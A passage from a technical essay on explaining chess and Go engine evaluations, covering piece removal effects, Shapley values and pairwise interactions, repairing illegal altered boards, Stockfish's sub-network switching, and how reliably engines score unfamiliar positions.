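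*An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) compared the two sets of weights and found that they divide non-linear effects quite differently. It also found that fitting a formula with the Shapley weights gave much more accurate estimates than averaging sampled orders. Those tests used decision trees, including one with 100 features of which only three mattered. It is unclear how large the improvement would be for a chess engine.

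LIME's results can also vary from run to run because it alters its inputs at random. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook. Sampled Shapley values can vary between runs too, but they estimate a definite value that does not depend on a choice of weights.

### How much should nearly empty boards count?

The Shapley value's weights are also a choice, and they give every coalition size equal importance. A piece is equally likely to be added at any point in the order, so with n pieces each size has a total weight of 1/n. With 14 pieces, a board can hold from 0 to 13 of the others, so half the weight goes to boards that hold six or fewer.

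The removal effect compares the full board with the same board without the piece. This comparison has a weight of only 1/14, or about 7%, and with 30 pieces the weight falls to about 3%. The comparison between the two kings alone and the two kings with the piece has the same weight.

Many of these boards have little to do with the position we want to explain. In a crowded middlegame, an extra pawn may improve White's chances only slightly, but when nearly everything else is gone, the same pawn may promote and win. A defender that is vital in the actual position may be useless on boards without the attacking queen. Spinnato acknowledges that the values describe average contributions over many configurations and do not give the change that removing the piece would cause.

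Sharing credit also makes each member of a large group look less important. Suppose an attack by four pieces gains White 0.4 but fails completely if any one of them is missing. Each piece is the last of the four to be added in a quarter of the orders, so each gets 0.1. This division is fair, but White would lose the full 0.4 if any one of the four were lost.

Kwon and Zou (2022), in *WeightedSHAP*, question whether equal weights are best even for ranking features. In one simulation, they ranked the 100 correlated inputs of a simple linear model by different methods. They then revealed the inputs to the model, highest-ranked first, and added up how far the prediction was from its original value after each step. With a correlation of 0.6, the total error was 1.65 for Shapley values, 1.49 for a method equivalent to single removal, and 0.77 for a weighted average with weights chosen to reduce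 this same error.

This evidence applies only loosely to chess. Kwon and Zou average over the values a missing input might have had, given the others, rather than deleting it. Their single-removal values were also the hardest to estimate accurately, whereas an engine can calculate a removal effect from two evaluations. But the simulation shows that values can add up to the total and still rank the features poorly. Kwon and Zou note that multiplying every value by a positive constant would keep the features in the same order, although the sum would then be wrong.

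Including some emptier boards helps because removing one piece at a time cannot detect redundancy. If two rooks can each do the same job, removing either one alone has no effect, and the job's importance shows only when both are removed. But removing just two pieces is enough to reveal this. For a player who wants to understand the position on the board, weights that favour nearly complete boards therefore seem more suitable than equal weights, even though the pieces' values would no longer add up to the total.

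### Measuring interactions between pairs

Shapley values divide credit among pieces without showing whether the pieces are redundant or complementary. If pieces A and B together raise White's evaluation by 0.4, each gets 0.2, whether either piece alone would give the full gain or White needs both. To tell these cases apart, we need to measure how the pieces interact.

*Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) sets out the basic calculation, which uses the four combinations of presence and absence. For two pieces x and y in a position P, it is

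I(x, y) = E(P) − E(P without x) − E(P without y) + E(P without both)

If either A or B alone is enough, the interaction is 0.9 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 0.5 = −0.4. If White needs both, it is 0.9 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = +0.4. So for two white pieces, a negative interaction indicates that they are redundant, and a positive one that they complement each other. For two black pieces the signs are reversed, because their contributions lower White's score.

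This is quick even on a full board. Thirty pieces form 435 pairs, so the original board, the single removals and the double removals come to 466 boards, which take about 47 seconds to search at 0.1 seconds each. Every board also differs from the position we want to explain by at most two pieces.

However, interactions depend on the scale used for the score. In Spinnato's example with two rooks and a queen, the interaction between the rooks is only −0.04 with the queen on the board, but −0.47 without it. Without the queen, one rook brings White's score close to 1, so the other can add almost nothing. If we convert the scores back to centipawns with the same curve, the interaction is close to −600 in both cases, so the apparent change in how the rooks work together comes mostly from the score saturating near 1.

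A pair's interaction can also depend on which other pieces are present. The best-known summary is the Shapley interaction index, which *KernelSHAP-IQ* (2024) defines as a weighted average over coalitions of the other pieces. Like the Shapley value, the index gives every coalition size equal total weight, and the averaging can cancel out real interactions. In Spinnato's position, the interaction between the queen and the rook on e3 is +0.21 when the other rook is present and −0.21 when it is absent, so the index is almost exactly zero.

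*High Dimensional Model Explanations* (2020) gives a more general example, in which the output is 1 if at least half the features are present and 0 otherwise. Two features are complementary when the others present are two short of the threshold, because both are needed, and redundant when the others are one short, because either is enough. The Shapley interaction index gives these two situations equal weight but opposite signs, so every pair scores zero.

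Other indices give different answers for the same function. The Banzhaf index, which weights all coalitions equally, is negative, while an index from *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) is positive. In *Faith-Shap*, Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) explain that indices can disagree because the properties that single out the Shapley value for individual features do not determine a unique answer for groups. They obtain a unique index by also requiring it to come from the best approximation of the model by a formula with interaction terms. For a particular chess position, we can avoid choosing an index by reporting the interaction on the actual board, without averaging.

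### Larger groups in Go

Go players have long thought in terms of groups, because a stone's value depends heavily on its connections. *Explaining AlphaGo* (2019) looked for the stones whose value depended most on a newly placed stone. In one example, Go players who interpreted the results said a black stone scored highly because it worked with the new stone to escape from surrounding white stones.

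Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game and Let People Learn*, measured how groups of up to ten stones interact in the evaluations of KataGo, a strong open-source Go program. They chose five black and five white stones on each board and left the others in place, which limited the combinations to 2¹⁰ = 1,024. They then divided the network's evaluation into "AND" effects, which appear only when every stone in a group is present, and "OR" effects, which appear when at least one is. In this scheme, a Shapley value gives each stone an equal share of the effect of every group it belongs to.

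More than 90% of the possible interactions were small, partly because of the method, which selects the division with the smallest total interaction and treats small changes in the network's output as noise. The noise allowance is large enough to turn a 50% chance of winning into 59%. Even so, a single board typically needed 100 to 250 interactions, which Zhou and colleagues considered too many for teaching.

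They also found that KataGo's evaluation levelled off when one colour had many more stones than the other. As with saturation in chess, this created apparent interactions among large groups, so they corrected for it by subtracting an average score for each degree of imbalance.

To make the results easier to use, Zhou and colleagues calculated values for 50 groups of stones that they selected with advice from professional players. Some values matched the professionals' judgement, such as a low value for a stone that wasted a move, but others confused the professionals. In one position, a group of three stones favoured White by 1.00 on the network's log-odds scale, while a group that shared two of those stones favoured Black by 1.15. Zhou and colleagues present such cases as possible new knowledge about Go, but the values could equally result from the way the method divides up the evaluation,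 or from how KataGo evaluates boards with missing stones.

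## Which altered boards can be evaluated at all?

Removing a piece can leave a board that breaks the rules of chess, and no engine can meaningfully evaluate such a board. This is uncommon when we remove one piece at a time. It happens more often with Shapley values, because boards with many pieces missing have more open lines to the kings.

A board breaks the rules if it lacks a king, or if one player is in check when it is the other player's turn. Players may not end a turn in check, so such a position cannot occur in a game. Other altered boards obey the rules but could hardly arise in play. Suppose one piece shields White's king on e1 from a rook on e8, and another shields it from a bishop on a5. If both shielding pieces are removed, White is in check from the rook and bishop at once, which no single Black move could have caused. An engine can still evaluate the board, because White clearly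 has to move the king. Many altered boards are ordinary positions, such as a rook endgame with one pawn fewer.

Even an ordinary altered board may have little in common with the original. *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* (Hammersborg and Strümke, 2023) rejects perturbation methods for chess on the grounds that moving a single piece often changes everything, so two boards that look almost the same can be very different positions. Legality is therefore only a minimum requirement and does not guarantee that an evaluator judges the altered board well.

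### What a removal can break

Kings are the easiest case because programs leave them on the board. A network like Leela's could output a number for a board without a king, since its input for that piece would be empty, but the number would be meaningless.

Removing any other piece can expose a king. Tang and colleagues show a position with White to move in which a black pawn on g6 stands between White's bishop on e4 and Black's king on h7. Without the pawn, Black is in check on White's turn, which is illegal, so the pawn has no removal effect. If it were Black's turn, the same removal would give a legal board, and Black would have to get out of check.

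In the three-piece example where White has rooks on e3 and e4, the legality of the altered boards also depends on whose turn it is. The rook on e4 shields White's king on f3 from the black queen on c6. It is White's turn, so all eight boards are legal. If it were Black's turn, the two boards that have the queen but not the e4 rook would be illegal.

A chess position also includes information that the pieces alone don't show, such as castling rights, which record whether a king and rook have stayed on their original squares. If White still has the right to castle kingside and we remove the rook from h1, the program has to cancel that right too. The lost option then counts toward the rook's removal effect, which seems fair, since White cannot castle without the rook. Removing the bishop from f1 helps White castle by clearing a square between the king and the rook. If White urgently needs to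 castle, this gain partly offsets the loss of the bishop.

The en passant rule lets a pawn capture an enemy pawn that has just advanced two squares, but only on the next move. Suppose White has just played a pawn from e2 to e4, next to a black pawn on d4. The position's data then list e3 as the square where Black may capture. If we remove the e4 pawn, the program should delete that entry because the pawn it refers to is gone. The program should also delete the entry if it gives White the move, since only Black could have used it.

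Removing pieces causes fewer problems in Go and Breakthrough, which have no king. In Go, every group of stones needs at least one empty point next to it. Removing a stone only creates empty points, so it cannot leave another group without one. In Breakthrough, a removal ends the game only if it takes a player's last pawn.

### Earlier positions

Leela's usual input includes the current position and the seven before it. In the AlphaZero-style networks that Hammersborg and Strümke describe, each of these eight positions takes up 21 maps of the board. Twelve of these maps show where each type of piece stands for each player, and the others record details such as whose turn it is and who may castle.

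If a program deletes a knight only from the current position, the knight still appears on the seven earlier boards. The input then resembles a game in which the knight vanished without being captured. If the program deletes the knight from all eight boards and the knight moved during those turns, two consecutive boards will be identical, as if a player had passed. Some of the earlier boards may also be illegal without the knight.

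The choice of earlier boards can affect the evaluation. Hammersborg and Strümke point out that a network that takes earlier boards as input may give different predictions for the same position, depending on how the players reached it. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tried replacing a position's real history with blank boards, copies of the current board, or an invented but valid sequence of positions. In most cases Leela's output hardly changed, but in some it changed a lot, for reasons they could not identify.

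They solved the problem by training the network further until it behaved the same with or without a history. The new version solved puzzles as well as the original and played evenly against it. Some of its internal components also seemed to work as before, though this was an informal impression. Without such training, the safest option is to treat both boards' histories the same way, for example by repeating each board eight times. This avoids the vanishing knight, but both inputs remain unusual.

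### Ways to repair an illegal board

The simplest solution is to skip the piece, as do Tang and colleagues and *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019), which introduced SARFA. Partly for this reason, 1% of the values in Tang and colleagues' data are missing, or about one for every four or five positions.

With White to move, the pieces that cannot legally be removed include black pieces that shield Black's king, such as pinned pieces, and white pieces that could give a discovered check by moving out of the way of a rook, bishop or queen. Both kinds often matter in tactics, so a saliency map that leaves them blank may omit the most interesting pieces on the board. Leaving them out probably has little effect on averages over millions of pieces.

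A Shapley calculation requires a value for every coalition, so Spinnato's program cannot skip illegal boards. Instead, it gives the move to the other player. This changes the evaluation by the value of one turn, called a tempo. A tempo may be worth little in a quiet position, but it can decide the game when both players have pieces under attack.

Changing the turn does not always produce a legal board. If White is in check in the original position and we remove a piece that shields Black's king, both kings are in check, so the position is illegal whoever is to move. Spinnato's program then assigns a value of 0.5, the score for a draw. Spinnato says this keeps the method well defined while minimising bias, but the bias can be large when one side is winning. A piece whose removal triggers this rule gets a removal effect of +0.45 if White's original score is 0.95 and −0.45 if it is 0.05, whatever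 the piece's type or colour.

### When the repair produces the number

A small endgame shows how much a change of turn can distort a removal effect. White has a king on g1 and a queen on d1. Black has a king on d8, a pawn on d7 and a bishop on g4. White is to move.

White's queen and Black's bishop attack each other, and neither has a defender. White can take the bishop and then win easily, so the position scores almost 1. If we remove the black pawn, the queen attacks Black's king on White's turn, which is illegal. The program gives Black the move, and Black takes the queen with the bishop. A king and bishop cannot force mate against a lone king, so the altered board scores 0.5. The pawn gets a removal effect of 1 − 0.5 = +0.5, as if it helped White.

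We can separate the effect of the pawn from the effect of whose turn it is by giving Black the move on both boards. With the pawn on the board, Black takes the queen and can win by promoting the pawn, so White's score is 0. Without the pawn, the game is a draw.

| Method | Score with the pawn | Score without the pawn | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip the pawn | 1 | none | none |
| Give Black the move only after the removal | 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
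| Assign a draw | 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| Give Black the move on both boards | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The effect of +0.5 therefore combines −0.5 from the pawn with +1 from the change of turn. In general, if W and B show who is to move, then

E(P, W) − E(P \ x, B) = [E(P, W) − E(P, B)] + [E(P, B) − E(P \ x, B)]

The first bracket is the value of the turn, and the second is the removal effect with Black to move. Reporting only the second removes the distortion but measures something slightly different, because it is not actually Black's turn. The second also can't be computed if White is in check in the original position, since giving Black the move would then be illegal.

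Changing the turn also affects one of Spinnato's published examples. White has a king on c4, queen on a8, rook on f3 and pawn on f4. Black has a king on f7, queen on g1, rook on d7 and pawns on e7, e6, g7 and g6. White is to move, and Black is winning. The method gives the f4 pawn a negative value because it blocks White's own rook, and Spinnato explains that White is checkmating Black without it.

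This is true only after the program changes whose turn it is. Without the pawn, the rook attacks Black's king while White is to move, so the board is illegal. With Black to move, it is checkmate because the white queen and rook cover the king's empty escape squares, Black's own pawns occupy the others, and no black piece can block the rook or capture it. White's score rises from nearly 0 to 1, so the pawn's removal effect is about −1. Scoring the board as a draw instead would have made the effect about −0.5.

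Here the large effect does come from the pawn, since Black should win the full position whoever moves first. But the Shapley value depends on many more repaired boards. The nine pieces besides the kings give 512 coalitions, and 128 of them include the rook but not the pawn. All 128 are illegal with White to move, but only four are checkmate once the turn is changed to Black. Since the rook is added before the pawn in half of all orders, half the weight in the pawn's Shapley value comes from comparing a board with White to move to one with Black to move.

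Programs could report how many boards they repaired and how much weight those boards carried, so that readers could tell which pieces' values depended heavily on the repair.

### Moving a piece

Moving a piece to another square keeps the material the same, so the change in evaluation shows how much the piece's location matters. Moving pieces also makes it possible to score the king. *Explaining a chess agents moves using local interpretable model agnostic explanations*, a thesis from the University of Debrecen, adapts LIME to move pieces as well as remove them. On 102 chess puzzles, the adapted method performed about as well as existing techniques. This result is encouraging, but it does not establish that the king scores are accurate, because removal-only methods produce no king scores to compare them with.

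Kings can be crucial to a position. In a game between Denis Khismatullin and Pavel Eljanov, White's best move was to move the king to g1, but Spinnato's method could not assign the king any importance. It highlighted other pieces, including a black pawn on d3 whose absence allowed White to force mate on several altered boards.

We can measure how much the king's location contributes by taking the evaluation of the actual position and subtracting the average evaluation with the king on other squares. If White's score is 0.80 with the king where it is and averages 0.55 with the king elsewhere, the king's location contributes +0.25. This is the value of the king's location, not of having a king, which the rules of chess leave undefined. The result depends on which squares we include. Using adjacent squares shows whether a small step matters, while using squares across the whole board mostly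 shows that a king can be safer in one area than another.

Squares can be compared fairly only if the same player is to move each time. If we put Khismatullin's king on g1 and give Black the move, we get the position after White's best move. A deep search should score it about the same as the original position, so the difference would be close to zero even though the king move was essential. If White is still to move, White has in effect been given an extra move.

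Moving pieces can also make the position illegal. A king cannot stand next to the other king, or on a square the opponent attacks when it is the opponent's turn. Moving a king also cancels any castling rights it had. A pawn cannot stand on the first or last rank. Any piece can expose a king by leaving its square, or give check from its new one.

### Swapping and adding pieces

Replacing a piece with a weaker one keeps its square occupied, so no new lines open. Replacing a queen with a rook on the same square shows how much the queen's diagonal moves contribute. This swap cannot create a new check, because a queen already attacks everything a rook would attack from there. The same is true of replacing a queen with a bishop, or a bishop with a pawn of the same colour, provided the pawn is not on the first or last rank. Replacing a knight with a pawn is less safe, because the pawn may attack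 a king that the knight did not.

Swapping a piece for a weaker one avoids many of the illegal boards that removal creates, but it measures only the difference between the two pieces. If we replace a bishop with a pawn, the change in evaluation shows how much better the bishop is than a pawn on that square, and leaves out whatever both would do there, such as blocking a rook. Pawns have no weaker substitute, so a swap would not help with the g6 pawn in Tang and colleagues' example.

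Researchers can also change the type of piece that a move attacks. *Fork around and find out part 3 interpreting the knight*, a post on the forum LessWrong, examines a component of the chess network Maia-3 that affects only knight moves. When the knight's threat was genuine, the component supported the move more strongly for more valuable targets. When the threat was not genuine, it suppressed the move, least for a pawn and increasingly for a bishop, a rook, and a queen. Removing the target would not have shown how the effect varied with the target's value.

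Removal also cannot measure the importance of an empty square, because there is nothing on it to remove. Puri and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, noting that an empty square or file can be essential to a move, and suggest adding pieces instead. Feng and Li (2023), in *A Computer Game Decision Interpretation Method Based on Salient Features*, report that Liu and colleagues extended saliency maps to the blank areas of the board in 2021.

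An added piece brings its own value, so adding a white pawn usually helps White whether or not the square was important. One way to reduce this effect is to add a white pawn, then a black pawn instead, and average the two scores. Suppose a position scores +50 centipawns. It scores +80 with a white pawn on e5 and −140 with a black pawn there. The average is −30, which is 80 centipawns below the original score and suggests that White benefits from keeping e5 empty, perhaps because a rook needs the open file.

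The average does not remove the pawns' influence completely, because they attack different squares. A white pawn on e5 attacks d6 and f6, while a black pawn there attacks d4 and f4. Adding either pawn could also give an illegal check or create a position that is very unlikely to arise in a game. For example, suppose White has a pawn on b2 and a dark-squared bishop on g5. If a white pawn is added on d2, the original bishop could not have left c1, so the one on g5 would have to be a promoted pawn.

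### How Jenner and colleagues chose their boards

Jenner and colleagues' goal was to find out whether Leela's network looks ahead to future moves internally, without an outside search, not to score pieces. For each of about 22,500 difficult puzzles, they needed a second board that looked almost the same but had a different best move.

They first generated a few hundred candidates for a typical position. Each candidate differed from the original in only one way:

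- an added pawn of either colour;
- a missing pawn;
- a piece other than a pawn on a different, previously empty square.

The material therefore never changed by more than one pawn. They discarded illegal boards instead of repairing them, which was practical because they needed only one suitable board per puzzle.

They then compared Leela's network, which has 109 million parameters, with a much weaker one that has 390,000. They kept a candidate only if Leela's probability for the original best move fell below 10% and the weaker network's log-odds for that move fell by no more than 0.2 (for example, from 50% to about 45%). A larger drop often meant the change had an obvious effect, such as placing an enemy pawn where it could capture the moving piece.

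Another filter removed boards that Leela rated as much better for the player to move than the original board. On such boards, the original move often looked worse only because the change had created a better one, for instance by putting the enemy queen where the player could capture it. From the remaining candidates, Jenner and colleagues chose the board that changed the weaker network's move probabilities the least. They set the cutoffs by looking at examples and describe the exact numbers as somewhat arbitrary, but they did not adjust them to improve the main experiment's results.

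In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and a rook gives mate on h4. The altered board differs from the original on h6. Jenner and colleagues ran Leela on both boards, then copied the internal values for one square at a time from the altered board into the calculation for the original. Copying the values for h4, where the rook would land two moves later, had a large effect in the middle layers. Across all the puzzles, copying the layer 10 values for the third move's destination lowered the log-odds of the correct move by an average of 1.88. Excluding that square, the first move's destination and the altered square, the largest effect from any square averaged 0.55.

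Much of this procedure would also suit piece attribution, especially the small changes, the legality check and the network that needs no history, but the way it selects boards would not. Jenner and colleagues chose changes for their large effect on Leela, so averaging over boards chosen this way would exaggerate how much a typical piece matters. A fair score for a piece needs a rule for choosing boards that does not depend on how much the evaluation changes.

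## Can the evaluation of an unfamiliar board be trusted?

An altered board can be legal and still be unlike anything in the evaluator's training data. Machine-learning researchers call such an input out-of-distribution. If we delete Black's queen from a balanced grandmaster middlegame, every remaining piece stands on a sensible square, but strong players rarely reach a board like this because whoever lost the queen for nothing would resign. An engine still scores the board, but the score doesn't show that it may be less reliable.

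### How errors enter a removal effect

Suppose every position has a true value V, such as the score White would average from it in games between very strong players. The evaluator's output is this value plus an error e:

E(P) = V(P) + e(P)

Putting this into the formula for the removal effect gives

v(x) = [V(P) − V(P \ x)] + [e(P) − e(P \ x)]

The first bracket is the piece's true value. The second is the error in the attribution, which equals the error on the original board minus the error on the altered one.

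For example, suppose White's true advantage is 50 centipawns and the engine gives 55. Without one of White's knights, the true value is −280, but the engine gives −130. The knight is worth 330 centipawns, but the method calculates only 185. The engine is off by only 5 centipawns on the original position, but by 150 on the board without the knight, which nobody will ever play. The attribution is therefore wrong by 145 centipawns.

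An evaluator that is accurate on real positions can therefore still give wrong attributions. The reverse also holds, because errors that both boards share cancel out. If an engine overrates White's attack by 80 centipawns with and without a certain pawn, the pawn's removal effect is unharmed. When the errors on the two boards have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the attribution's error is

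√(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

If an evaluator's typical error is 10 centipawns on real boards and 60 on altered ones, and the errors are uncorrelated, the typical error in the removal effect is about 61 centipawns. If the typical error is 60 on both and the correlation is 0.9, it is about 27. An evaluator that is less accurate on real boards can therefore give more accurate removal effects if its errors are similar before and after a piece is removed.

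The error on the original board also doesn't affect how the pieces rank, because it shifts every removal effect in the position by the same amount. Only errors on the altered boards can put two pieces in the wrong order.

Shapley values depend on many more altered boards, and checking that the values add up to the total doesn't reveal errors in those boards' scores. In the example where either piece A or piece B alone is enough to raise White's score from 0.5 to 0.9, each should get 0.2. If the evaluator wrongly scores the board with A alone at 0.7, A gets 0.1 and B gets 0.3, but the sum is still 0.4. As long as the full board and the bare kings are scored correctly, errors on the boards in between only move credit from one piece to another.

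So far we have treated e as an error, which is appropriate if we want to know what a piece is worth in the game. If we only want to know how this particular network responds when the piece is missing, there is no error to remove, because E is what we are measuring.

### How one removal can switch the network

Stockfish has a feature that makes its errors on the two boards less alike than we might expect. Its network has a shared first layer, but after that it uses one of eight separate sub-networks, numbered 0 to 7. Stockfish's source code from 2022 chooses among them with the rule

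k = ⌊(N − 1) / 4⌋

where N is the number of pieces on the board, including the kings, and the brackets mean rounding down. The Chessprogramming wiki gives the same rule. Boards with 21 to 24 pieces go to sub-network 5, boards with 25 to 28 to sub-network 6, and full or nearly full boards to sub-network 7. The removal loop applies the rule afresh after taking each piece off. If the original board has 5, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 or 29 pieces, every single removal therefore compares the output of one sub-network with the output of another.

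Tomasz Sobczyk's sample position, the one with the white queen on d8, happens to be such a board. It has 25 pieces, so sub-network 6 scored the original and sub-network 5 scored all 23 altered boards. The same printout, which Next Chess Move reproduces, also gives the score that each sub-network would assign to the original position. Here are three of them, in pawns and from White's point of view:

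| Sub-network | Intended piece count | Material part | Positional part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 21 to 24 | −0.40 | +2.00 | +1.60 |
| 6 | 25 to 28 | −0.57 | +2.12 | +1.54 |
| 7 | 29 to 32 | −3.38 | +2.00 | −1.37 |

These figures let us separate the switch from the removal. Writing E₅ and E₆ for the two sub-networks,

E₆(P) − E₅(P \ x) = [E₆(P) − E₅(P)] + [E₅(P) − E₅(P \ x)]

The first bracket is 1.54 − 1.60 = −0.06 for every piece. The switch therefore made each white piece look 0.06 pawns less valuable and each black piece 0.06 pawns more valuable. This hardly changes the queens' values, but Black's pawn on e5, shown as +0.12, would have been +0.18 if sub-network 5 had scored both boards.

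So the switch did little harm in this example. The last row of the table shows that sub-networks can disagree far more, since sub-network 7 puts Black ahead instead of White. Almost all of the difference is in the material part. However, sub-network 7 was trained on boards with at least 29 pieces, so this board is well outside its range, while it is only one piece outside the range of sub-network 5. The gap of nearly three pawns is therefore better evidence of what happens when a sub-network is used on an unfamiliar board than of the jump a user would see between 29 pieces and 28.

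Because the shift is constant within a position, it does not change the order of the signed removal effects. It can distort measurements of interactions between pairs of pieces more seriously. With 26 pieces on the board, the original position and all the single removals use sub-network 6, but every double removal uses sub-network 5. If the two sub-networks' evaluations differed by half a pawn, every pair would appear to have an interaction of about half a pawn in the same direction, even if the pieces did not interact.

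The rule also sorts boards by piece count alone, which works better for boards from real games than for artificial ones. In a real game, a board with eight pieces is an endgame, and the kings have usually moved up the board to take part. A Shapley calculation can also produce an eight-piece board by removing most of the pieces from an opening position, but the kings are then still on e1 and e8, and any remaining knights are on their starting squares. Stockfish evaluates this board with a sub-network trained on endgames, even though the board doesn't look like one.

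### Misjudged boards in Go

Go provides the most direct evidence that small, irrelevant changes can ruin an evaluation. In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) added one or two stones to positions from recorded games. They allowed only "meaningless" stones, mostly inside territory that one player already controlled, where an extra stone gains nothing. To check this, they had a strong version of KataGo search the original and altered boards with 800 simulations (steps of tree search) and required that the chance of winning change by no more than 0.1. They then looked for altered boards on which a program's value network was badly wrong, despite being nearly correct on the original.

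They found such boards in nearly every game. With two added stones and no search, KataGo's network was off by at least 0.5 somewhere in every game and by at least 0.7 in 94% of them. A single added stone caused an error of at least 0.7 in 86%. Three amateur players checked 100 examples from across the experiments and could quickly confirm for 90 of them that the added stones were meaningless.

Lan and colleagues added stones, but we can read their one-stone results backward, as the removal of the extra stone from the altered board. Removing it changes the correct value by at most 0.1. The network's evaluation was within 0.15 of the correct value without the stone and at least 0.7 away with it, so the calculated removal effect must be at least 0.7 − 0.15 − 0.1 = 0.45. A saliency map would therefore show a nearly worthless stone as one of the most important on the board.

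These were worst cases, however. Each game had about 600,000 altered boards on average, and the search succeeded if it found one bad board. Finding an error of 0.5 took about 6,000 evaluations of KataGo's network per game, and finding one of 0.7 took about 45,000. A researcher who removes thirty pieces from one position is unlikely to come across such a bad board by chance. A Shapley calculation with 10,000 boards is more likely to include one, though any single board has little effect on the result.

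The programs' playing strength did not predict how robust their values were. KataGo wins over 99% of its games against Leela Zero, a Go program that shares its name with the chess engine, yet a single stone produced errors of 0.7 in 86% of games for KataGo and 70% for Leela Zero. Among the recorded games, the attacks succeeded least often on those in which AlphaGo Master beat human champions. Lan and colleagues suggest that the winner is clearer in a lopsided position. If that carries over to chess, an engine should still identify the winning side after we remove a queen, even if its estimate of the margin is imprecise.

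### Unusual boards in chess

Chess has a broad test of moves on unfamiliar boards, but not of evaluations. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a 270-million-parameter transformer to predict Stockfish's best move. So that they could test it on kinds of board it had never seen, they removed from about 528 million training positions the 2.5 million that can arise only after a pawn promotes, such as boards with three white queens or with two white bishops on squares of the same colour.

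| Test boards | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Extra pieces of one type | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Two bishops on the same colour | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Many white knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with promoted pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% |

The boards in the fourth row are deliberately absurd, with White having two to four rooks and up to fifteen knights against a bare king. The network still made a legal move nine times out of ten, but its move almost never matched Stockfish's. On these strange boards, the legality of its moves held up much better than their quality, so output that looks normal is poor evidence that the network can evaluate the position correctly.

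The fall from 56% to 30% probably overstates how much the unfamiliar material hurts move choice, because the sets differ in how many good moves a position offers. Where several moves are equally good, choosing a different one from Stockfish does not make the play worse. On the absurd boards, White presumably has a great many winning moves. Puzzles give the fairest comparison because each has only one good move at every step, and on puzzles the unfamiliar material lowered the score by less than three percentage points.

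Removing a piece is also milder than most of these changes. It never creates a third queen, and the resulting boards usually resemble positions in which someone has blundered. The experiment supports moderate confidence in the network's evaluations after single removals and much less in its evaluations of boards far from normal play. It doesn't provide an estimate of the error e, because a network can choose the right move and still be wrong about the score.

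### What search can correct

Search helps when the strange feature of a board disappears within a few moves. The developer of Renegade, a smaller chess engine, warns that its network works best in positions without winning captures, since engines leave tactics to the search. Removing a defender often creates a winning capture, but a search can play it, continue until the position settles, and evaluate that board instead. If the search reaches checkmate or a forced draw, it doesn't need the network's evaluation.

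Search helps far less when the strange feature persists. Suppose the network overrates White by the same amount c in every position the search reaches, perhaps because White is a rook ahead in all of them. The search still compares moves correctly, because every score contains the same c, but the final score is V + c however deep the search goes. The removal effect then includes the full error c.

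Stockfish had a case like this until recently. From version 16.1 to version 18, it used a second, smaller network for positions with a large difference in material. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260504-0632* (2026) records the network's removal and points to a test game with a fortress, a defensive set-up that the stronger side cannot break despite its extra material. The engine seemed to misjudge the fortress because looking further ahead only produced more positions with the same imbalance, which all went to the small network. Removing that network slowed the engine by about 2.5% on the developer's machine but weakened it less than such a slowdown normally would, which suggests that the small network's poorer evaluations had been losing games. According to Stockfish's notes on version 19, the change improved play in positions where the small network had underperformed.

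LiChess Tools, Tang and colleagues, and Spinnato all computed removal effects with versions of Stockfish that had the second network. Removing a queen from a balanced position creates the kind of imbalance that made Stockfish use that network. The main network would therefore have scored the original board in most cases, and the weaker one would have scored the altered board in many. It is unclear how much this changed the published values, but it would have affected queens and rooks more than pawns. Stockfish's own display avoided the problem because its loop called only the main network.

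In AlphaZero-style programs, a misled network can also misdirect the search. Lan and colleagues repeated their value attack on KataGo with different amounts of search, using 19 games that AlphaGo Zero had played against itself:

| Simulations | Games with an error of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 1 (network only) | 100% |
| 5 | 95% |
| 10 | 95% |
| 25 | 89% |
| 50 | 58% |

Fifty simulations are few for serious analysis, and the trend suggests that more would help further. But the improvement is slow at first, and one example shows why. Black could kill a large group of white stones by playing at E1, and KataGo found this move on the original board. After Lan and colleagues added two meaningless stones, the policy gave E1 such a low probability that 50 simulations did not reveal its strength. Alpha-beta search does not depend on a policy in this way, but it also examines some moves far less deeply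 than others.

### Must the inputs be realistic?

Researchers who explain image classifiers and statistical models have argued about unrealistic inputs for years. When a network's accuracy falls after someone deletes part of a photograph, the deleted part may have been important, or the damaged photograph may look unlike anything in the training data. In 2019 Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed a test to separate the two explanations, called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They deleted the pixels that an attribution method ranked highest from every image in the dataset, trained a new network on the damaged images, and measured how much accuracy it lost. Because the new network was trained on damaged images, their unfamiliarity could no longer explain the loss. Several popular attribution methods were no better at finding important pixels than random selection.

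However, retraining produces a different network, which can learn to rely on the remaining pixels. Its accuracy therefore shows how much information the deleted pixels held, but little about how the original network used them.

In chess, removing a piece also changes the position's correct value, so we could retrain a network in two ways. Training it on boards with missing pieces, using the correct value of each board, reduces e(P \ x) and makes removal effects more accurate. If we instead hide a piece but train the network to predict the full position's value, we measure how well it can do so without information about that piece.

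In 2022, Saachi Jain and colleagues studied how deleting parts of an image affects a network that has not been retrained. Blacking out patches of a photograph removed evidence, but it also pushed convolutional networks toward particular wrong answers, such as "crossword puzzle", which a grid of black squares resembles. They called this missingness bias. Vision transformers showed much less of it because they take an image as a list of patches, so patches can be left out of the list instead of blacked out.

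Shapley values make this problem worse because they require a score for every subset of the inputs. In 2020 Christopher Frye and colleagues argued for filling in the missing inputs only with values that could realistically accompany the ones still present. Two models can agree on every realistic input and differ greatly on unrealistic ones, so an explanation that depends on unrealistic inputs may describe behaviour that never occurs in use. Likewise, two chess networks could give identical scores to every position that players ever reach, yet removing the same knight could change those scores by different amounts.

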